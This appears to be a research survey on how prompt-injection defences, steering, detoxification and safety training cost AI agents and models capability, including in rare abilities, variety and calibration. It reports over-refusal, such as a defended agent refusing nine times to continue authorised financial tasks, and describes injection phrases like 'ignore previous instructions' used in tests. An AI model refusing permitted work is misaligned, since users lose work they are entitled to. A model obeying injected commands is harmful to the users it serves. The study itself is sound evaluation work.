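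First-step failures predict the final loss poorly. StruQ damaged the first steps of both models equally, but it lowered Mistral's completion rate by 36 points and Llama-3's by 6. Llama-3 failed 75 first steps but finished 78 tasks, so it recovered in at least 56 of the 75. Its drop from 84 finished tasks to 78 could be due to chance. Many of Llama-3's first outputs were malformed, and a prompt to try again may have produced a valid action, in which case much of the apparent loss was an elicitation gap.

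SecAlign had the opposite effect on Mistral. The model began 52 tasks with a valid action and finished one. If each attempt had independently had a 54% chance of being valid, ten attempts would have included at least two valid actions 99% of the time. That would have been enough for the easiest tasks, since undefended Mistral finished 22 tasks in two steps or fewer. The failures must therefore have persisted from one attempt to the next. In one run, the agent checked a bank balance as asked, then refused nine times in a row to proceed with financial transactions. Li and Zhao always took the model's most probable output, which makes identical refusals more likely than in products that add some randomness.

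The training examples suggest why. In one, the user asks for the contents of a file that contains an injected command. In the preferred answer, the model refuses to obey the command and notes that the file looks hostile, but never gives the user the contents. A model trained on such examples learns to stop when it sees something suspicious. A useful defence would teach it to ignore the command and continue the user's task.

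### What the completion rates leave out

Li and Zhao define completion in one place as finishing with a correct result, but elsewhere they explain that the software also counts a run as complete when the agent finishes with a wrong answer. The results fit the second definition better. In every row, the percentages of tasks that were completed and tasks that ran out of steps add up to 100%. Under the first definition, this would mean that the agents never finished with a wrong answer, which is unlikely for small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

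The results for StruQ on Llama-3 raise the same doubt. The agent finished 40 tasks within two steps, but only 22 tasks had a valid first action. So in at least 18 tasks, the first step failed and the agent ended the run at the second, before any tool had returned a result. Unless the software left some retries out of its count, the agent answered these tasks without looking anything up. If all 18 answers were wrong and the undefended model's answers were right, StruQ would have lowered Llama-3's score by about 25 points instead of 6. Checking the stored answers would show whether they were right.

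Li and Zhao gave agents harmless tasks but added an attack-like phrase to 30% of tool outputs, so an agent that read five outputs had an 83% chance of seeing at least one. This is a fair test of whether a defence overreacts to suspicious wording, but it probably overstates the capability loss in an ordinary office, where few documents contain phrases like "ignore previous instructions". A run without the phrases would show how much of the loss they caused.

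Meta SecAlign finished one task fewer than undefended Llama-3. The proper baseline is Llama-3.1, the model Meta started from, but the paper gives no completion rate for it. In a separate run that put tool outputs in the special message type, Meta SecAlign finished 87 tasks, three more than Llama-3. With 97 tasks, neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. The result still weakens the paper's general claim that defence training destroys agents' competence, since the one defence a large company built for release seems to have done little harm.

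This evidence all comes from short tasks. Ten steps are too few for slight unreliability to compound, and the large losses came from models that got stuck almost at once. Even a defence as mild as Meta SecAlign could considerably reduce performance over 500 steps, and AgentDojo would not detect the reduction.

### Steering that stops harmless actions

Steering can cause a similar loss without any retraining. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models tools for finance, healthcare, education and legal work. For each model, they took the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts as a "refusal direction". Adding a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs should make it more likely to refuse.

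In Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, the dose that removed nearly all unsafe tool calls also removed 87–90% of harmless ones. In Gemma 3 27B, the largest dose that left the output readable reduced unsafe calls from 12% of harmful prompts to 4%, but also cut harmless calls by 82%. Smaller doses had a better trade-off. One reduced Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% with no change in harmless tool use. Another reduced Command R 7B's unsafe calls from 12% to 4%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 3% to 18%.

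Steering mostly made the models act less often rather than choose safer actions. Wherever a model still used tools on more than a tenth of the harmful prompts, more than half of its calls remained unsafe. Gupta and colleagues suggest steering only when an unsafe call is likely, which would leave most harmless steps unsteered.

They recorded only whether the model made a call and did not carry the calls out. A missing call is not always a failure, because a model can answer some harmless requests in words. An unchanged call rate on a few hundred prompts does not rule out a small loss per step that would matter in a long task, and it does not show that the calls had the right arguments.

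### Whether refusal is the wrong tool for agents

In a later paper, *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), Li and Zhao argue that these losses come from applying a chatbot method to a different problem. Instructions for a weapon are harmful as text, so a chatbot can learn to recognise and withhold them. But an agent's command to delete a user's account is the same whether or not the user had permission to order the deletion. The harm depends on the authority the user granted, which Li and Zhao say is missing from the text the model reads. A model trained to refuse can then learn only surface signs of danger, such as the word "override", and will stop harmless work that shares them.

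They would judge each action on three things: whether it does what the user wants, whether it stays within the granted authority, and whether it is free of an attacker's control. A single refusal score merges the first and third and ignores the second. They therefore call the alignment tax "an artifact, not a price". They propose least privilege, an old computer security principle that gives a program only the permissions its task needs. Software outside the model would check each action against those permissions, and the developer could then drop the training that made the model refuse.

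The word "artifact" is misleading if it suggests that the loss exists only in the scoring. SecAlign reduced the number of tasks Mistral finished from 49 to one, and better scoring would not change that. The argument is stronger as a claim about methods, that the loss results from teaching refusal and another method might avoid it.

Li and Zhao also claim that defence training can make a model less safe. Their main evidence is that undefended Llama-3 refused 83% of 289 attack prompts, while the versions trained with StruQ and SecAlign refused 37% and 27%. However, they chose 160 of those prompts because an undefended model refused them and a defended one complied, so much of the gap results from how the prompts were selected.

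An outside check also has a capability cost. Someone has to specify the permissions for every task, and a check that wrongly blocks 0.1% of actions would interrupt 39% of 500-step runs, as would a classifier that wrongly blocked the same share. Li and Zhao list both how to specify authority and the rate of false blocks among their open problems.

### Measuring authorised work alongside safety

*AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that separates how risky a task looks from whether the agent has permission to do it. Each of 1,000 tasks has four versions, which use the same tools and a similar workflow. The two most relevant here are one that looks risky but is authorised and one that looks routine but leads to a forbidden action. An agent that only becomes more cautious will do better on the routine-looking version and worse on the authorised one.

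They also trained a small model that reads an agent's reasoning just before each action and rewrites that reasoning if the agent is about to refuse authorised work or do something forbidden. The agent then chooses its action again. The table shows the percentage of authorised tasks that look risky but were completed, and the percentage of forbidden tasks handled safely, with and without the small model.

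| Model | Authorised tasks completed | Forbidden tasks handled safely | Completed with module | Handled safely with module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7 | 99.5 | 57.8 | 99.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7 | 99.5 | 68.4 | 99.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1 | 97.4 | 60.7 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2 | 66.4 | – | – |

Comparing the ordinary and uncensored versions of Qwen3.8-27B comes close to comparing a model with and without safety training. The ordinary version's completion rate on the authorised tasks was 53 percentage points lower, so caution stopped it from completing tasks it was able to do. The comparison is inexact because removing the refusals may have changed the model in other ways. Yang and colleagues also designed these tasks to look dangerous, so the loss on everyday work is probably far smaller.

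The result reverses when the score covers all four versions of the tasks. The ordinary model then scores 71.9% for usefulness and the uncensored one 51.4%, because the benchmark counts a safe refusal of a harmful task as correct. That is a reasonable way to rate a whole product, but it hides the capability loss. To measure that loss, a tester has to score completion on harmless tasks alone.

The module raised completion of the risky-looking authorised tasks in all ten systems Yang and colleagues tested, by an average of 18.2 percentage points. It doubled GPT-5.5's completion rate without making the model more likely to carry out forbidden tasks that looked routine, though safety across all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. The module's 14-billion-parameter rewriter is unlikely to have given GPT-5.5 new skills, so the model could probably already do most of the recovered work. Completion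 also depended on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 completed 28.1% of these tasks in the coding tool Codex and 36.6% in OpenClaw, whose instructions push the agent to keep using tools until the task is done.

Yang and colleagues also tried GuardAgent, which writes a program to check tool calls from outside the model. With GuardAgent, GPT-5.5 completed 18.2% of authorised tasks, down from 28.7%. Li and Zhao propose a slightly different check, which reads its rules from a list of granted permissions, whereas GuardAgent generates them. Still, the result shows that moving a check outside the model does not guarantee a smaller loss of capability.

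The benchmark also gives reason to doubt Li and Zhao's premise that the model cannot see what it is allowed to do. In these tasks, evidence about permission appears in the environment as the agent works, and the module used it to recover authorised work. Their argument still holds if permissions are not recorded anywhere the agent can read, which may be the case in a real office. The results also depend on a language model that simulated the tools and on automatic grading. Human and automatic grades for usefulness were within one point of each other 91% of the time, but on a scale of 0 to 3 one point can separate a pass from a fail.

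### Training that rewards finishing harmless tasks

Li and Zhao's strongest claim is that no training on inputs and outputs can make an agent's actions safe. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) report a partial counterexample in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*. Their method, MOSAIC, lets the model write out a safety check before an action and gives it a refusal tool for ending a task. During training, another model compares complete runs of the same task in pairs and picks the safer and more appropriate one. It can therefore pick a run that finishes harmless work over one that refuses it.

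The table gives results, in percent, on a benchmark that MOSAIC's training did not include. A direct injection puts the attacker's instructions in the user's prompt.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Direct injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90 → 84 | 55 → 42 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 44 → 85 | 46 → 29 |
| Phi-4 | 78 → 91 | 19 → 28 |

Qwen2.5 became harder to attack but lost six points. On a separate test of harmless multi-turn tool use, its score rose from 21.0% to 28.5%, so whether it lost or gained capability depends on the benchmark. Phi-4 became more useful but easier to attack, so it is an example of relaxing a safety measure.

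Qwen3's gain of 41 points appears as a large negative capability cost. The safety checks can hardly have caused it, because the trained model wrote a check on only 0.1% of turns in another test. The training also penalised long outputs, and the average turn on harmless tasks shrank from 1,172 tokens to 262. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer endless reasoning loops. Training the same model with the same length penalty but no safety preference would show how much the safety preference raised or lowered performance.

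These results make it hard to argue that training must ruin an agent, but they do not refute the whole argument, because a model could get better at resisting an attacker's instructions without getting better at staying within the user's permissions.

### Why long tasks seldom measure the cost

METR's time horizon would be a natural unit for the capability lost to a safety measure. A tester would run the model with and without the measure on the same tasks, fit a curve to each set of results and compare the two horizons. A drop from eight-hour tasks to six-hour ones would mean more to most customers than a lost point on MMLU.

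The difficulty is that a large change in the horizon produces only a modest change in the success rate. METR's curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. With β = 1, which matches METR's 2025 results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fairly well, an agent with an 8-hour horizon would have these success rates, in percent:

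| Length of task | Baseline | Horizon 10% shorter | Horizon halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 94.1 | 93.5 | 88.9 |
| 2 hours | 80.0 | 78.3 | 66.7 |
| 8 hours | 50.0 | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| 32 hours | 20.0 | 18.4 | 11.1 |

If all runs were independent, a tester would need about 130 runs of each model on 8-hour tasks to detect a halved time horizon four times out of five. Detecting a 10% reduction would take about 5,700 runs of each. Giving both models the same tasks would lower these numbers, but detecting the 10% reduction would still exceed most budgets.

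Long tasks are also scarce because each one takes a lot of work to make. Someone has to write it, a skilled person has to spend hours or days doing it to establish its length, and a program has to be able to check the result. In 2025, METR had too few tasks to measure with confidence the task length at which agents succeed 95% of the time, although that length is closer to what a business would want to know.

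Few long tasks exist, and repeating them only partly makes up for the shortage. Zhao cites a finding that a model's repeated runs of a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases in METR's data, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Twenty runs on one task therefore give a good measure of how a model does on that task but little information about how it would do on others. Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models on the same task, unless the task is so easy or so hard that both always get the same result.

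The choice of tasks can also distort the comparison. METR's suite mixes general software work with cybersecurity, so a classifier that blocks hacking would lower the time horizon partly by blocking what it was designed to block. A tester would need to decide beforehand which tasks are legitimate and report the cybersecurity tasks separately.

A developer can test a classifier by saving the transcripts of long harmless runs and passing them through it afterwards. This shows how many runs the classifier would have interrupted and whether the false alarms cluster. The same transcripts can be used to test every new version of the classifier, which is less expensive than running the tasks again. Measuring the effects of training or steering requires new runs, because the changed model would take different steps from those in the transcripts.

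## Losses in rare capabilities

Rare abilities, like long tasks, are hard to test. Each run of a long task is expensive, and an ordinary benchmark may not contain a single question that needs a given rare ability.

An ability can be rare because few users need it, such as knowledge of a minority dialect or an unusual specialism. The loss of other abilities, such as writing varied stories or stating confidence accurately, shows only across many outputs. Some abilities are rare only in tests, because nobody has yet thought to test them.

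### How many random questions it takes

Suppose one use in 10,000 needs a certain ability, and a tester draws n items at random from real use. The chance that at least one item needs the ability is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If one item in 10,000 tests a rare ability, a random sample needs about 30,000 items to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A random sample the size of MMLU (14,079 questions) would miss the ability 24% of the time, and one the size of MT-Bench (80 questions) would miss it more than 99% of the time.

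To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 80% to 60%, a tester needs about 80 relevant items. If one item in 10,000 is relevant, a random sample would have to contain about 800,000 items to include that many, while a targeted test needs only the 80. A large developer may have millions of stored requests, but someone would still have to pick out the relevant ones and work out good answers to them, which amounts to building a targeted test.

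Targeted tests are therefore the only practical remedy, but the tester has to know which abilities to test. The best clues often come from the harmless documents that a filter removes or the harmless requests that a classifier blocks, which show what kinds of content the safety measure misclassifies as harmful. User complaints also help, as do automated searches like the one Ko and colleagues ran on unlearned models. None of these methods can show that a list of affected abilities is complete.

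### Text by and about minority groups

One such clue came from research on toxicity, the field's word for abusive or offensive language. People who label text often mislabel African-American English as toxic. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so a classifier trained on the labels learns to associate words such as "gay" and "Muslim" with abuse. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested whether methods that make a model less toxic would therefore make it worse at handling harmless text by and about these groups.

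"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" tested four methods for reducing toxic output on GPT-2 medium, a small pretrained language model. It measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and rises as a model predicts text less well. One method, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations while it writes. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in what the paper calls White-Aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities. The two sets of tweets came from different collections, which may explain part of the difference.

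The dialect comparison is cleaner, because each tweet in African-American English had an equivalent in White-Aligned English. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American versions. Under the strongest setting of another method, GeDi, it was almost 400 times as high. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers compare continuations of 100 half-tweets, 50 in each dialect. All the treated models tended to change the subject when the prompt was in African-American English.

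Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar pattern at DeepMind after filtering the training data of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Their strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. It raised the loss by 0.9 on the most toxic test documents, as intended, but also by 0.17 on the least toxic ones. The original model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on text about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, the loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted better than text about European Americans.

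The usual checks would have missed the filtered models' losses in African-American English. Human raters saw little difference in how grammatical or comprehensible the models' text was. The dialect made up only 0.07% of the documents in the training collection, so a model's average score on similar documents would hardly change even if it lost the dialect completely.

Loss can fail even as a targeted test. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on a model's output accepts any given text with probability at least ε, it can raise the loss per token by at most

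−ln ε / n

where n is the length of the text in tokens. A filter that discarded 99% of everything the model wrote about female actors could therefore raise the loss on 100-token passages about them by no more than 0.046. A tester would have to generate text on the topic and count how much survives.

In recent assistants, the loss may appear as refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) gave 26 models questions from opinion surveys in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries, and compared their answers with people's. The assistants refused 23.9% of questions on sensitive topics, such as religious tolerance and gay rights, and 12.4% of everyday ones. Over three stages of training, one 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo, went from refusing 9% of sensitive questions to 19% and then 36%, but the answers it still gave did not become less accurate.

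Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly makes models withhold cultural knowledge rather than lose it. When a model refused to answer, they read the probabilities it had given to the possible answers. On a four-point scale, the answers implied by these probabilities differed from the survey average by about 0.85 points, compared with 0.93 for the answers that models gave freely. The gap is small, and the refused and answered questions differed, so the refused ones may have been easier. Stronger evidence is that the team could get a model to give the answers it had withheld by removing a "refusal direction" from its activations.

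The main result comes from only 29 sensitive questions. When Zahraei and colleagues expanded the set to 222, the average advantage of the withheld answers disappeared. GPT-5 showed almost no excess refusal and had the highest accuracy on the sensitive questions, so the loss seems avoidable.

Nearly every model, including those built for Arabic, was less accurate when asked questions in Arabic, Persian or Turkish instead of English. Zahraei and colleagues could not tell whether the drop came from poorer cultural understanding in those languages or just poorer language ability. Millions of people write in each of these languages, so the results may understate the problem for languages with little text online. Chen and Jumelet's grammar tests covered many more languages but did not isolate the effect of safety training.

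### Variety across many answers

A model can lose variety without any single answer getting worse. Suppose a baseline model has ten equally good plots for a ghost story and picks one at random, while the treated model always uses the same one of the ten. A judge who reads one story from each would give them equal marks. In sixteen stories from each, the judge would find about eight plots on average from the baseline and only one from the treated model.

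Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind on LLaMA 7B in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They compared a version trained on written examples with one that had also gone through RLHF, drawing 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. After RLHF, the summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, how often the summaries contradicted one another, showed no meaningful difference. Early tests on models trained to follow general instructions also showed no meaningful difference, though Kirk and colleagues suspected that their measures worked poorly on longer answers.

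Later work by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, narrows this finding. They measured how much the outputs of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models varied in meaning at every stage of training, over 15 tasks. The Think models reason before answering, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models skip the first two stages. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the raw model's variety.

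| Model | Training on examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Most of the loss of variety came from training on written examples, before any training on preferences. The Think models lost more at that stage, probably because just two other models wrote all their examples. Kirk and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning reduces variety. It had little effect here, but it rewarded answers that a program could check rather than answers that people preferred.

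Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers only. Lost variety among correct answers made up less than 10% of the drop on HumanEval, a programming test, 57–64% in mathematics, and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. On stories, which have no correct answer to check against, the Think and Instruct models lost 63% of their variety, although a model acting as judge preferred their stories to the raw model's more than 97% of the time.

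Variety matters most when legitimate opinions differ. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, and then told them to answer from the other side. The models almost immediately began to choose the trained side by default. With more training, they also became worse at adopting the other view on request and at recognising which answer expressed it.

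Some of this loss was an elicitation gap. Some models that no longer chose the opposing answer from a list could still argue for it in their own words, although further training weakened this too. Training the models only to recognise the two sides restored much of the lost ability. Dierking and colleagues deliberately made their training one-sided, so the experiment shows how a minority view can become unavailable, but not how often this happens in commercial models.

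### Calibrated confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it rates 90% likely to be right are right 90% of the time. Checking calibration also takes many answers. If a model is right only 80% of the time when it is 90% confident, a tester needs about 85 of those answers to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap.

Accuracy scores do not measure calibration. A model could answer 80% of questions correctly both before and after treatment while its confidence rises from 80% to 99%. Anyone who uses that confidence to decide which answers to check by hand would check too few. A laboratory that stores the answer-letter probabilities from its MMLU runs could use them to measure the change.

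In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that post-training had made the model's calibration worse. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes this as a possible effect of RLHF on models generally. A 2025 study by Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, cited in Young's *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (2026), counts lost calibration as part of the alignment tax and proposes merging models to improve the trade-off. These sources treat the loss as a continuing problem but do not establish how much of it comes from safety training.

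Less variety also removes another way to judge confidence, which is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. On school arithmetic, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the raw Olmo model's accuracy by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model was already right 93% of the time, but Karouzos and colleagues also point out that 16 nearly identical answers provide no independent check.

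### Which losses come from safety training

The 2021 detoxification studies come closest to isolating the effect of safety measures, because they used raw models and a treatment meant only to reduce toxicity. The studies of variety and calibration mostly measure the effects of other training. Kirk and colleagues rewarded good summaries, and the Olmo stages mix safety examples with mathematics, programming and conversation. A developer who removed all the safety examples might still see most of the same loss of variety.

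Safety measures can reduce variety by themselves, though. *UniDetox* (2025) reports that a safety instruction placed before the prompt greatly reduced the variety of models' output but did little to reduce toxicity. The weights stayed the same, so training cannot explain the loss of variety. Testing a neutral instruction of the same length would show whether the safety wording caused it.

Safety examples alone can also cause over-refusal. In *Safety for Whom?* by López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), training Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political persuasion raised its refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts from 2% to 74%.

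For assistants, the better baseline is a model trained only to be helpful. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes one based on GPT-4o. Its developers removed safety-related requests and refusals from the training data, then rewarded the model for answering every query. Because that reward is an added intervention, comparing this model with the ordinary GPT-4o would not fully isolate the effect of safety training.

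OpenAI used another design for *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). It trained two models with the same amount of safety training and the same other data, varying only the style of the safety training. Comparing the two models can show which style does less damage to a rare ability, but not how much damage safety training does in total, because both models have had it.

### A geometric account of uneven losses

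Young offers a theory of why safety training damages some abilities more than others. One can treat a model's activations at any layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each ability to another, the direction in which a small shift would improve that ability fastest. Safety training shifts the activations, and the penalty for drifting from the original model limits the shift to some length B. If the whole shift goes in the safety direction, then

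change in ability = B × cos α

where α is the angle between the ability's direction and the safety direction.

In two dimensions, suppose that safety points east and training shifts the activations one unit east. An ability that points north is at a right angle to safety, so the shift does not change it. The table follows from Young's definitions, with B = 1. The last column shows how much safety can still improve if training must leave the ability unchanged.

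| Angle to safety | Change in ability | Tax rate (cos² α) | Safety gain with ability protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | +0.50 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 120° | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 150° | −0.87 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Young's "tax rate" for an ability is the squared cosine of the angle between safety and that ability, so it doesn't show whether the ability gets better or worse. An ability at 60° improves and one at 120° gets worse, but both have the same rate. Under the paper's definitions, safety and ability improve together at angles near 0°, yet Young describes these angles as the hardest case, in which safety reduces ability the most. The unsquared cosine would better indicate which abilities are at risk.

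Protecting one ability can also harm another. In the example, training can protect the ability at 120° by turning the shift 30° towards the north, which reduces the safety gain from 1 to 0.87. But an ability that points south, which the original shift would not have affected, then loses 0.5. A developer who tests only the protected ability will see no loss of capability. A real model has many more dimensions in which to avoid such side effects, but a developer can deliberately avoid only the directions that someone has measured.

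Young predicts that some of these losses will shrink as models grow. Two unrelated directions overlap only by chance, and in a space with d dimensions their squared cosine averages 1/d, or about 0.0002 for 4,096 dimensions. Other overlaps come from the tasks themselves and would remain at any model size. Young expects the losses in arithmetic and translation to disappear, but not those in persuasive writing and chemistry.

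The paper contains no experiments. Young shows that the theory fits several earlier findings, including the reasoning losses that Huang and colleagues measured. He does not count these findings as evidence, because any theory with an adjustable degree of overlap would fit them too. The most direct test would be to measure the angles before safety training and check whether they predict which abilities decline most.

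Even if the theory passes its tests, it will be of limited help with rare abilities. It describes small shifts averaged over all inputs, and the shift on an unusual input may differ from that average. Measuring an ability's direction also requires a test of that ability, so the method could only rank losses that researchers already suspect.

### Whether a rare loss matters

Developers cannot test everything, and one could argue that a loss affecting one use in 10,000 is too small to deserve attention. The HumanEval result supports this for some losses, since most of the variety that disappeared there consisted of wrong programs. But frequency alone can't settle the matter, because the expected loss per use is

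frequency of the use × fall in success rate × value of a success

Suppose a safety measure lowers the success rate by 1 percentage point on a task that makes up a tenth of all uses, and by 40 points on a task that makes up one in 10,000 uses. If a success is worth the same on both tasks, the total loss on the common task is 25 times as large. But if a success on the rare task is worth 500 times as much, perhaps because it means spotting a dangerous drug interaction, the total loss on the rare task is 20 times as large.

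Small losses can also add up. If a thousand abilities are each needed in one use out of 10,000, together they are needed in up to a tenth of all uses. An individual may also constantly need an ability that is rarely needed overall, as when someone always writes in a minority dialect.

Losing a rare capability matters less if users can easily get the same help from another model or a human specialist. Request logs record how often people use a capability, but not how much a successful response matters to them or what alternatives they have. To find that out, a developer would have to ask the people affected, including those who have already stopped using the product.
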